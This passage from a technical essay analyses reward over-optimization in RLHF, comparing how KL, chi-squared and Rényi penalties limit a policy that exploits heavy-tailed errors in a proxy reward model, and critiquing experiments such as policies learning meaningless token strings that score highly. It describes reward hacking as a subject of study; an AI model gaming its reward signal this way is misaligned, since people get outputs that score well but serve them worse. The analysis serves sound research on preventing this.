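U(y) − b > β log(1/π0(y)).

For example, a string of 133 tokens at about 10 nats per token has a log-probability of about −1,340. At β = 0.1, it gets most of the probability if its reward is more than about 134 points above the baseline. Its probability rises abruptly near that threshold, from less than 1% at an advantage of 133.5 points to more than 99% at 134.5.

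Variation among the ordinary outputs' rewards raises the threshold, because tilting also favors the best of those outputs. If the ordinary outputs' rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, log Z_rest increases by 1/(2β²), or 50 nats at β = 0.1, and the string's reward must be 5 points higher to reach the threshold.

The threshold is much lower when many outputs share the feature that earns the reward, because we can replace π0(y) with their total probability. If the reward depends on only five of the 133 tokens, the negative log of that probability is about 50 nats rather than 1,340, and an advantage of 5 points over the baseline is enough. A short phrase that wrongly earns a high reward is therefore a greater danger than a long, exact string with the same reward.

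With a KL budget, the corresponding limit is log(1/m), where m is the total probability of the highest-scoring outputs under π0. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a different divergence, that a policy with at least this budget can produce only those outputs. The same holds for KL, because such a policy multiplies the probability of each of them by 1/m. They describe this case as rare in continuous problems, but with finitely many outputs, some finite budget always allows it.

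Developers can also lower the threshold without changing β by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one during training, as some do. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round reaches its optimum, k rounds are equivalent to one round with β/k. At β = 0.1, ten rounds would reduce the string's threshold from 134 points to 13.4. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β gave similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes the difference to how the optimization proceeds, which the formula for the optimum does not describe.

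### The cost of an optimized string for Starling 7B-alpha

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. They scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, and the rewards were approximately normal, with a longer left tail. They also scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, but that result was ambiguous because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. They gave more weight to the first test because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

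To look further into the tail than a sample of 16,000 texts allows, they searched with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly changes tokens to raise the reward. The best string it found had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1,339.70 under the chat model.

They then considered a policy that produces this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chat model. Its KL divergence is approximately

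0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats,

and its average reward rises by

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257.

The string therefore requires about 520 nats per unit of reward. The paper writes the second calculation as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019, but gives the result as 0.02571. That result is correct if the chat model's average reward is −0.3329, so the formula is probably missing a minus sign. The KL formula has the same problem with the log-probability.

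At β = 0.1, the string would need an advantage of 134 points to dominate the optimal policy, but it has only 2.57. It would dominate only if β were below about 0.0019. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could achieve a much higher average reward by producing only the best one in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary outputs. If the rewards stay approximately normal that far into the tail, this would raise the average reward by nearly 5 standard deviations.

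The calculation rules out this string as a source of high reward at low KL divergence, but it doesn't rule out others. The search maximized reward without regard to probability, and its result was almost as improbable as 133 tokens chosen uniformly at random, which would require 1,380 nats. More natural strings with the same reward could require far less. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the space and that stronger methods might find higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues report that optimizing token strings against a newer reward model can produce heavy-tailed rewards.

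The highest reward alone doesn't settle the question. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* reports that the highest rewards found in two reward models, with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, were below 100, and treats this as consistent with light tails. But at β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 90 outweighs the KL penalty for shifting to any output, or group of outputs, if the shift requires less than 900 nats of KL divergence.

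These tests also measure the proxy reward rather than its error. Kwa and colleagues note that the proxy could be light-tailed even if the true utility and the error were both heavy-tailed, because their large values could nearly cancel. They don't expect this in practice.

### The local decay rate

All bounded rewards have the same formal tail class, so the *local decay rate* is more useful. This is how much the log probability density falls per extra point of reward. It behaves much like the hazard rate, although for a Pareto distribution with index 3, the local decay rate is 4/t and the hazard rate is 3/t.

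Tilting adds 1/β to the slope of the log density. The tilted density therefore falls as the reward increases where the original density's local decay rate is above 1/β, and rises where that rate is below 1/β. This means the tilted distribution has a peak at the highest reachable reward if the decay rate near that reward is below 1/β, but not if it is above.

Whether that peak holds most of the probability depends on the average decay rate over the whole range, −log F̄(t)/t, which is also the KL per unit of reward. In the Pareto example with β = 10, the tilted density begins to rise at t = 40, where the local decay rate falls to 1/β = 0.1. But the outputs near the top outweigh the ordinary ones only when the range extends to about 150, where the average rate also falls to 0.1. A cutoff of 100 therefore leaves the policy mostly unaffected, but a cutoff of 200 does not.

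The error's local decay rate near the top also determines the true gain once the policy has condensed onto a few outputs. For an independent normal V with variance 1, the frozen gain described earlier is about 1 point when this rate is 1 and about 0.01 points when the rate is 0.01.

The maximum reward that matters is the highest that training can reach, which may be well below the highest that exists. A run that samples ten million outputs from π0 would rarely see one that takes much more than 16 nats of KL divergence to reach, unless smaller rewards first shifted the policy toward such outputs.

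### Longer outputs and open environments

A longer length limit adds outputs, but whether it reduces the KL divergence needed to reach extreme rewards depends on how the reward grows with length. Suppose a policy can exploit an error by repeating some pattern for T tokens, each with probability e^(−c) under π0 given the tokens before it. The whole pattern then has probability e^(−cT). The table shows the reward's tail, up to the length limit, for different ways the reward can grow with T.

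| Reward for T tokens | Tail of the reward | KL per unit of reward as T grows |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Ends at the bound | Eventually rises |
| aT | Exponential, rate c/a | Stays at c/a |
| aT² | Weibull, shape 1/2 | Falls like 1/T |
| e^(bT) | Pareto, index c/b | Falls almost exponentially |

With c = 10, β = 0.1 and a reward of 0.01T², the pattern takes over once it is longer than about 100 tokens. At 50 tokens, its reward is 25, but taking over would require a reward of 50. At 1,000 tokens, its reward is 10,000, and only 1,000 is required. The same error could therefore be harmless under a short length limit and dominate under a longer one.

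The KL divergence from the reference policy might not grow in proportion to length. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a policy makes its answers agree by collapsing its reasoning, this divergence grows at least linearly with the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that the policy departs from the reference by at least a fixed amount on a constant fraction of tokens. If the reference assigns high probability to continuing a pattern after a few repetitions, later tokens add less divergence and the assumption fails.

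Agents that act in the world can earn rewards over a much wider range. Suppose a trading agent places an order with a positive expected profit, and each extra digit in the order's size multiplies that profit by ten. If π0 adds each further digit with probability 1/1,000, the probability of a profit a million times larger is 10⁻¹⁸, so the profit follows a power law with index 3. Always adding six digits increases the KL divergence from π0 by only 41 nats. Only the agent's credit and the size of the market limit the range.

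The number of possible outputs is still finite if the agent's episodes have a fixed length and it receives finitely many possible observations. But the environment, rather than the scale of a reward model, now determines the bound on the reward, and that bound may be too high to offer any protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes heavy-tailed rewards as much more likely in open-ended environments, especially when rewards depend on real-world outcomes.

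Current reward models seem closer to the Gaussian case over the range tested so far. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A scaling law derived from independent normal rewards explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, so the data provide little evidence about outputs that take hundreds of nats of KL divergence to reach. They also expect long-running agents to make over-optimization worse.

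### Pass-or-fail rewards

If the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, there are no extreme rewards. Let A be the probability that an output from π0 passes. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β), so developers can choose β to reach a given pass rate. If A is 1%, a pass rate of 90% requires a β of about 0.147.

However small β is, the optimal policy never multiplies any output's probability by more than 1/A, and its divergence never exceeds log(1/A), or 4.6 nats in this example. A single string that requires 1,340 nats of divergence therefore can't get most of the probability unless almost nothing else passes.

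The test can still pass incorrect outputs. Suppose 1% of π0's outputs are correct and another 0.1% are incorrect but pass. As β goes to zero, the policy's outputs approach about 91% correct and 9% incorrect, the same ratio as among π0's passing outputs. If instead 0.1% of π0's outputs were correct and 1% were incorrect but passed, the policy's outputs would approach about 91% incorrect, but the share of correct outputs would still rise from 0.1% to about 9%.

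These guarantees depend on the KL penalty, because maximizing average reward alone does not favor varied outputs. Dymetman notes that some recent work omits the penalty when training with pass-or-fail rewards.

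## Do chi-squared and other divergences avoid the problem?

A KL penalty can't limit a heavy-tailed reward because it grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which an output's probability rises. A penalty that grows with a power of that factor is stricter and keeps the average proxy reward finite for many heavy tails. Whether the outputs become better still depends on how the error's tail compares with an exponential.

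### How each penalty reweights outputs

Let w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) be the factor by which a policy changes an output's probability. An *f-divergence* is the average of f(w) under the reference policy, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = w log w gives the KL divergence. Choosing f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, written χ² here. (Some papers define it as half this amount.)

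For any of these penalties, the argument that led to exponential tilting shows that at the optimum, U(y) − βf′(w(y)) must be the same for every output that the policy produces. For KL, f′(w) is log w + 1, so w is proportional to e^(U/β). For a penalty of (β/2)χ², the derivative is w − 1, so w rises in a straight line with the reward:

w(y) = (U(y) − t)₊ / β.

Here z₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The threshold t is the value that makes the probabilities sum to one, and the policy never produces outputs with rewards below t.

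The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, is log E_π0[w^α] / (α − 1). At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). The derivative of w^α is proportional to w^(α−1), so the best policy under a limit on this divergence has w proportional to (U − t)₊^(1/(α−1)), as Zhang and colleagues prove. The exponent grows as α approaches 1, and the rule approaches exponential tilting. When α is very large, the exponent is close to zero and the rule is nearly all-or-nothing. As α goes to infinity, the constraint becomes a cap, w ≤ C, and the best policy produces only the top 1/C of outputs, each C times as likely as under π0.

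| Penalty | Factor w is proportional to | What the proxy reward needs | Pareto indices it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | e^(U/β) | Finite M(1/β) | None |
| Chi-squared | (U − t)₊ | Finite second moment | Above 2 |
| Rényi, order α | (U − t)₊^(1/(α−1)) | Finite moment of order α/(α−1) | Above α/(α−1) |
| Cap, w ≤ C | 1 for the top 1/C, otherwise 0 | Finite mean | Above 1 |

In the earlier three-answer example, KL tilting at β = 1 raised the overrated rare answer from 1% of outputs to 50%, and true utility fell by 0.025. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 1, the threshold is −0.66, the plain, good and rare answers get probabilities of 0.462, 0.481 and 0.057, and true utility rises by 0.19.

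### Which tails each penalty can handle

The moment conditions in the table follow from Hölder's inequality. For any level η, a policy's average reward is at most η plus its average of (U − η)₊. With k = α/(α − 1), this gives

E_π[U] ≤ η + (E_π0[w^α])^(1/α) × (E_π0[(U − η)₊^k])^(1/k).

If the moment of order k is finite, a limit on the divergence therefore bounds the average reward. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this formula for the worst average loss among distributions near the training data and show that the bound is exact at the best value of η.

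Chi-squared fails when the variance is infinite. Suppose the reward has a Pareto tail with index k, and a policy raises the probability of outputs above t from t^(−k) to c/t, which adds at least about c points to the average. The chi-squared divergence is then approximately

(c/t)² / t^(−k) = c² t^(k−2).

For k = 3, χ² grows with t. With c = 10 and t equal to a million, the average rises by 15 points and χ² is 100 million, whereas the KL divergence was 0.0003 nats. For k = 1.5, χ² shrinks as t grows. With c = 10 and t equal to ten billion, the average rises by 30 points and χ² is 0.001. At k = 2, the χ² of one such change doesn't depend on t, but splitting the gain among n widely separated levels divides the total χ² by about n, so chi-squared also fails when the index is exactly 2.

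Developers who know only that the index is above 1.5 would need a Rényi order of at least 3. A cap on w works without knowing the index, as long as the mean is finite. Best-of-n sampling automatically caps w at n, because drawing n responses makes any given response at most n times as likely to be the output.

A budget on the Rényi divergence works, but a penalty of β times the divergence fails for every heavy tail, just as KL does. A policy that produces only outputs above t has a Rényi divergence of −log F̄(t) at every order, because w is constant on those outputs. For a Pareto reward with index 3 and t = 1,000, the divergence is 20.7, so a penalty with β = 10 subtracts 207 from an average reward of more than 1,000. Raising t improves the objective without limit. A chi-squared penalty avoids this because the same policy has a χ² of about a billion.

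Financial modellers changed divergences for the same reason well before RLHF. *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* (2012) replaces KL with a divergence based on a power of w because exponential tilting fails for lognormal and Student t distributions. It notes that minimizing this divergence is equivalent to minimizing a Rényi divergence.

### How far can the averages move?

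For chi-squared, a short calculation bounds the change in any quantity with a finite variance. Applied to the error X, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[X] − E_π0[X] = E_π0[(w − 1)(X − E_π0[X])] ≤ σ_X √χ².

A policy can move the mean by at most the standard deviation times the square root of the divergence. The Pareto with index 3 has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a χ² of 0.01 allows a rise of at most 0.087 points. The same bound applies to decreases, and to the mean of V. Under KL, a heavy left tail in V let policies lower its mean arbitrarily far with almost no divergence. Chi-squared prevents this if V has a finite variance.

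Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for Rényi divergences when rewards have Weibull-type tails of shape q, including heavy ones with q below 1. For any policy, the rise in average reward is at most

C × (2^(1/q) × [D_α(π‖π0) + c]^(1/q) + 2),

where C measures the scale of the reward's variation and c is a positive constant that depends on α and q. Because of c and the final 2, this bound doesn't vanish when the divergence does. For q = 1/2 and α = 2, it allows a rise of at least 8.9C at zero divergence, when the policy is π0 and the actual rise is zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is much tighter for small budgets. For a large Rényi budget ε of order 2, however, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows like e^(ε/2) and the Rényi guarantee only like ε^(1/q).

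The theorem excludes lognormal and Pareto rewards, whose tails are heavier than any Weibull's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a Rényi budget prevents catastrophic Goodhart "in the reward model". That qualification matters because the theorem bounds the proxy reward but not true utility.

### What the theorems about true reward guarantee

Two papers led by Audrey Huang argue for chi-squared because it measures how well a proxy reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let ε now be the proxy's root mean squared error on outputs from π0. Under any other policy, the average size of the error is at most ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is that policy's chi-squared divergence from π0. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound.

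*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies this to choosing among samples from a fixed model. Its algorithm, inference-time pessimism, draws responses from π0 and accepts each with probability proportional to (U − t)₊, which approximates the best chi-squared policy without training. The paper proves that, for any policy π* with *coverage coefficient* C* = 1 + χ²(π*‖π0) and a suitable β, the algorithm's average true reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times ε√C*. For the exact chi-squared policy with β = ε/√C*, the constant is 2.

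The theorem assumes that rewards lie between zero and a known maximum, and that the algorithm draws enough samples. It doesn't assume that the errors are independent of the true reward. Best-of-N can't match this guarantee in general. Even with the best choice of N, its worst-case shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), which is 0.01 rather than 0.001 when ε is 0.001. Choosing N too large increases the shortfall.

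The guarantee is less useful when C* is large. If ε is 0.01 and π* produces only the best 1% of outputs, C* is 100 and the shortfall is at most 0.2 points. If π* produces only the best one in a million, C* is a million and the bound rises to 20 points. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm, some pair of proxy and true rewards with the same ε leaves a shortfall of at least a quarter of ε√C*.

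Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, bring the idea to training on human comparisons. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization, which expresses the reward through the log of w. The new expression is

U(y) = β(w(y) + log w(y)) + a constant,

which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty plus a KL penalty. The KL part is there because a pure chi-squared policy gives some outputs zero probability, and the reward of such an output can't be recovered from its probability. The chi-squared part keeps w from growing exponentially. If rewards range over 10 points and β = 1, w is never above about 8.8, compared with up to 22,000 under KL alone.

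With n comparisons, χPO falls short of any policy π* by at most order √(C*/n), if β is chosen to suit π*. Guarantees for standard methods depend instead on how well the data cover every policy the network could represent, including bad ones. The theorem assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and R, that the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 400 when R is 3 and 485 million when R is 10. So χPO addresses errors from limited data when rewards have a small range, which is a different problem from an unbounded heavy tail.

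Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume less about the errors. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy and finite variances. For every policy that produces only outputs π0 can produce, they prove that

(true gain)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) × [(proxy gain)/σ_U − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

The proof splits U into a multiple of V and a remainder uncorrelated with V. The remainder's standard deviation is σ_U√(1 − ρ²), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far its average can move. Maximizing the right side is equivalent to maximizing the proxy reward minus σ_U√(1 − ρ²) times √χ². If V and X are independent, the coefficient of √χ² is σ_X.

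In the earlier case with σ_V = 1 and independent errors with σ_X = 2, the correlation is 0.447. At a χ² of 0.01, the best policy raises the proxy by 0.224. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.024, and the actual gain is 0.045. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement in every environment, because the lower bound may never be positive. For a language model that can reweight whole responses freely, a small enough χ² budget always makes it positive.

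They also argue that for agents, developers should penalize changes in the distribution of states that the agent reaches (its *occupancy measure*) instead of changes in its individual actions. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response.

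All of these guarantees depend on an average over π0 that rare outputs can dominate. An output with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and an error of a million adds 100 to the mean squared error, but a sample of 16,000 outputs would almost certainly not include it. Developers could then measure a high correlation and a small ε and choose a penalty that is far too weak.

### A finite proxy reward is not a true gain

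Under mild chi-squared pressure, the threshold t lies below nearly all rewards, so w − 1 is (U − E_π0[U])/β. If V and X are independent, the averages then rise by

σ_V²/β for V and σ_X²/β for X.

Under chi-squared, V's share of the proxy gain is σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²), whatever the shape of the error's tail. This is the same share as for Gaussian errors under KL. With a standard normal V and a Pareto error of index 3, V's share is 57%, while under a small KL budget nearly all of the gain could be error, so chi-squared is a real improvement here.

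Strong pressure changes the result. As β falls, t rises until the policy produces only outputs with very high scores, which is close to selecting outputs above a threshold. For a normal V that is independent of X, integration by parts gives E_π0[V(U − t)₊] = σ_V² P(U > t). Dividing by the normalizing factor E_π0[(U − t)₊] shows that

true gain = σ_V² / E_π0[U − t | U > t].

The denominator is the average amount by which outputs above the threshold exceed it. For smooth tails lighter than an exponential, this average excess shrinks to zero as t rises, so the true gain grows without limit. For an exponential error of rate λ, the excess approaches 1/λ and the gain levels off at λσ_V², the same limit as under KL. For the usual subexponential errors, the excess grows without limit and the true gain vanishes. Chi-squared therefore changes which tails give a finite proxy reward, but the exponential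 is still the boundary between tails that allow a large true gain and tails that don't.

The table shows approximate results for the best policy at several chi-squared budgets, with a standard normal V and an independent Pareto error of index 3.

| Budget for χ² | True gain | Rise in average error | V's share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.076 | 0.057 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 53% |
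| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 6.8 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 39 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 188 | 0.02% |

The true gain peaks at about 1.1 and then declines, even though the errors are independent of V and the proxy reward stays finite. Independent errors could never cause this under exponential tilting with a cutoff. Developers who use chi-squared therefore still need to choose the budget well, and they can't tell from the proxy reward alone when they have passed the peak.

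With finitely many outputs, the policy can put all its probability on an overrated answer. In the three-answer example with a chi-squared penalty, the policy at β = 0.1 gives the good answer 58% of the time and the overrated one 42%. At β = 0.04 or below, it always gives the overrated answer, and true utility is zero, compared with 0.29 under π0.

If errors depend on V, the true gain can be negative even under mild optimization pressure, but a chi-squared penalty bounds the loss. The optimal policy does at least as well as π0 on the penalized objective, so its proxy gain is at least (β/2)χ². Its average error rises by at most σ_X√χ². The true gain is therefore at least (β/2)χ² − σ_X√χ², which is never below −σ_X²/(2β). A KL penalty gives no such lower bound when the errors are heavy-tailed.

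### The cost of a stricter penalty

Some large changes are useful. Suppose π0 solves a problem once in a million attempts, and developers want a policy that solves it half the time. Reaching that rate requires a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats but a χ² divergence of 250,000. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution, a KL penalty produces this policy at β = 0.072, while a penalty of (β/2)χ² requires a β of about 0.000002. A cap on w would have to be at least 500,000. Any of these settings would also allow a wrongly rewarded output to become hundreds of thousands of times as likely.

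Thomas Kwa objects to Laidlaw and colleagues' result on the grounds that the new policy can't be exponentially more likely than the reference policy to reach any state, so he expects the method to help mainly when the reference policy is already capable. A lower bound proved by Huang and colleagues suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to chi-squared. If developers know only the proxy's mean squared error under π0, no algorithm can guarantee good results on outputs that π0 almost never produces. A less strict penalty allows larger improvements, but making those improvements safe requires better evidence about the proxy's errors on such outputs.

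Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose choosing the penalty separately for each prompt. They argue that chi-squared wastes good candidates on some prompts and prevents reward hacking on others, so they use a family of divergences between KL and chi-squared and estimate which one to use from the sampled rewards. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they call the distribution heavy-tailed when many responses score close to the maximum. This is different from having a tail heavier than exponential, so their rule doesn't show how to respond to rare, enormous errors.

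For lognormal and Weibull tails, a power of w is stricter than necessary. Kruse and colleagues construct intermediate divergences for such cases. For a Weibull tail of shape q, f(w) grows like w times a power of log w, and the power is slightly above 1/q. To see why, raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t, as before. The log of w is then about t^q, so with a power of exactly 1/q the cost is about

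(c/t) × (t^q)^(1/q) = c.

Each additional point of reward requires about the same increase in divergence at every level, as it does for KL with an exponential tail. With a slightly higher power, the required increase grows as rewards become more extreme. For q = 1/2, solving the one-in-a-million problem half the time would require a divergence of about 86, much closer to the KL figure than to the chi-squared one. But developers would have to know the shape of the tail in advance, and a divergence designed for a Weibull tail would fail if the tail were a power law.

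## What have experiments with heavy-tailed rewards found?

In the main experiment on heavy-tailed rewards, the policy's quality rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties. The theory predicts trouble for KL when tails are heavy, but the experiment also changed the scale of the rewards and used Rényi penalties that were stricter than its KL penalty, so the tails may not explain the whole difference. Other experiments have found collapses without artificially thickening the tail.

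### Rewards raised to a power

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the experiment in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Generalization for RLHF and SGLD*, which also contains the guarantee for Rényi budgets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on dialogues. They then used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train it against a proxy reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, four in this case, and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. A stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters stood in for true utility. They did not use its score, which they call the gold reward, in training.

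Open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavier themselves. They standardized the proxy reward r and replaced it with

sign(r) |r|^κ, for κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10.

This keeps the ranking of the outputs but stretches the extremes. If r is normal, the new reward has a Weibull-type tail with shape 2/κ. The tail is exponential at κ = 2 and heavy for larger κ. The three larger powers give shapes of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Since the experiment skips every power between 1 and 6, it can't show whether behaviour changes at κ = 2.

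They fixed β at 1 and tried Rényi orders from 1 (which is KL) to 10, so there were 40 combinations of order and power. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps, with an evaluation on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

With a KL penalty and the thickened tails, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from π0, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell sharply. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and leveled off. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of scores, error bars or repeated runs. The evidence for the collapse under KL therefore comes from three combinations, and the evidence for stability under Rényi penalties comes from 27.

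### Tail shape or reward scale?

Raising scores to a power also increases their scale. If the standardized scores are normal, the sixth power multiplies their standard deviation by 102. With β unchanged, this alone weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward by the same factor, which could cause over-optimization regardless of the tail's shape.

The table shows how much each change matters, using outputs that originally scored at least 4 standard deviations above average. The reference policy produces about one such output in every 32,000 responses, so producing only these outputs takes 10.4 nats of KL. The table lists the lowest reward among them and the resulting KL per point. The last two rows are comparisons that Zhang and colleagues did not run.

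| Reward | Standard deviation | Reward at 4 standard deviations | Nats per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, κ = 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| κ = 6 | 102 | 4,096 | 0.0025 |
| κ = 8 | 1,424 | 65,536 | 0.00016 |
| κ = 10 | about 25,600 | about 1 million | 0.00001 |
| Original, multiplied by 102 | 102 | 408 | 0.025 |
| κ = 6, divided by 102 | 1 | 40 | 0.26 |

At β = 1, concentrating on these outputs is worthwhile if it takes less than one nat of KL divergence per point of reward, which is true in every row except the first. Changing either the scale or the shape alone would be enough to make the ideal policy concentrate on extreme scores. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell which change caused the collapse. Training on the rewards in the last two rows would help to separate their effects.

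The paper's check on the tails has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that in a KL run, the moment-generating function of the reward at θ = −0.4 was 1.8 before the reward was raised to the eighth power and 5.8 million afterward. But a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 14 would also give 5.8 million. And because θ is negative, the calculation measures unusually low scores, whereas over-optimization depends on high ones.

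The original form of GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so rescaling the rewards has no effect. Zhang and colleagues describe their training signal as relative to the group but don't specify whether they used this step. If they did, it would also have limited the influence of extreme rewards on the policy, because no normalized reward in a group of four can exceed about 1.7.

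For example, suppose four responses have standardized scores of −0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5. Without the power, their normalized rewards are −1.35, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.35. With the eighth power, they are about −0.58, −0.58, −0.57 and 1.73, so training would reinforce only the best response and discourage the second-best, which it would have encouraged without the power. Replacing the score of 1.5 with 3 would barely change the eighth-power rewards. If rewards are normalized this way, the collapse might come from reinforcing only the best response, and have little to do with the far tail or the overall scale.

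### Equal β is not equal strength

The comparison between KL and Rényi penalties also doesn't control for penalty strength. For any policy, the Rényi divergence of order α above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, and for policies close to π0 it is about α times as large. At β = 1, a Rényi penalty of order 10 therefore acts at first like a KL penalty with β = 10. Some of the Rényi runs may have stayed stable only because their penalty was stronger. KL runs at β = 2, 5 and 10 would have tested this.

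Zhang and colleagues also plot the gold reward directly against the proxy reward, which avoids comparing different divergences. The curve turns down under a KL penalty but keeps rising under Rényi penalties over the range they observed. This is better evidence, provided that the Rényi runs reached the proxy rewards at which the KL curve turns down.

The Rényi theorem does not explain the result either. It covers a budget, but the experiment used a penalty, which fails for heavy tails at every Rényi order. If the rewards entered training at full size, the ideal policy would be no safer with order 10 than with KL, so the stability must come from the course of training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that high-order penalties discourage sudden large increases in the probability of a few outputs. This explanation is plausible, and the effect would be useful in practice, but it would not guarantee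 stability under longer training or a stronger optimizer.

The gold reward model provides weaker evidence for the plateau than for the collapse. Two reward models can share errors, since both learn to predict similar preferences. Shared errors would make the gold reward too high on exploitative outputs, so a fall in the gold reward probably reflects a real problem. A plateau is less reassuring, because human judgments might have fallen while the gold reward stayed level.

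### Adding Weibull noise

In a second version, Zhang and colleagues left the proxy reward's scale unchanged and added random noise from Weibull distributions with shapes of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, shifted to have mean zero. They set the scale parameter of the noise to the estimated standard error of the reward. The noise can be very large, because its standard deviation is 4.5 times the scale parameter at shape 0.5 and 1,900 times at shape 0.2. The gold reward again rose and leveled off at every shape.

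The main text describes KL as unstable with both kinds of heavy tail, but the appendix reports the noise experiment only for Rényi orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Without a KL run, we can't tell whether the Rényi penalty made any difference.

The noise also differs from a heavy-tailed reward error. If each scoring draws fresh noise with mean zero, the ideal policy is unchanged. The experiment tests whether training tolerates a very noisy signal, which matters to engineers but isn't the failure Kwa and colleagues describe.

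### A reward model that meaningless text can exploit

Zhang and colleagues also tested an open reward model with 8 billion parameters that gives very high scores to some meaningless strings of tokens. They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against it on 5,000 prompts, in a setting that let the policy exploit this weakness, and compared KL with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. A different reward model, given only the answers, without the prompts, supplied the gold reward.

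Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the reward distribution grew heavier. The targeted reward kept increasing, but the gold reward rose and then declined. Under both Rényi penalties, the two rewards rose together and the gold reward leveled off. The Rényi penalty of order 4 reduced the upper tail the most.

This is the more realistic of the two tests because nobody had to transform the reward to produce extreme scores. It also fits the doubt left by the Starling search, which found one improbable string but couldn't rule out others that are easier to reach. But this comparison looks at tails under the trained policies, whereas the theorems concern the tail under π0. A policy that has learned an exploit will produce a cluster of very high scores even if they were extremely rare before training. The lighter tail under Rényi penalties may only mean that those policies had moved less towards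 the exploit, and β was again 1 for every divergence.

### Choosing the reweighting for each prompt

Best-of-Tails, a method from Hsu and colleagues, chooses among sampled responses without changing the model. For each prompt, it sets the penalty between KL and chi-squared.

The experiments tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level multiple-choice questions (from MMLU), using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion. Answers to these tasks can be checked directly, so the evaluation doesn't depend on a second reward model. The experiments also included open-ended instructions, where a reward model judged the results. The baselines were best-of-N, exponential reweighting and the chi-squared method. The comparisons used up to 1,024 samples per prompt, and results were averaged over 10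 trials.

With many samples, best-of-N and exponential reweighting often lost accuracy while their proxy rewards kept rising. The chi-squared method avoided this but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared method without declining later. The paper plots these gains but doesn't tabulate them, and they varied. Best-of-Tails beat every baseline in one pairing on MATH, but it only matched best-of-N in one pairing on MMLU and the chi-squared method in one on GSM8K.

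These results provide little evidence about tails heavier than exponential, because "heavy tail" here means that many responses score near the maximum. In the paper's model, a prompt with a tail index of 4 has 32% of its responses within 0.01 of the maximum, while a prompt with an index of 0.25 has about one in 100 million. Hsu and colleagues call the first heavy-tailed and the second light-tailed, but for a KL penalty both are super-exponentially light.

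The method's threshold is also relative. In the main experiments, the midpoint is the median tail index across prompts, so about half the prompts get a rule closer to chi-squared however the rewards are distributed. The experiments support adapting the rule to each prompt, but they don't test the exponential boundary.

### Collapses without manufactured tails

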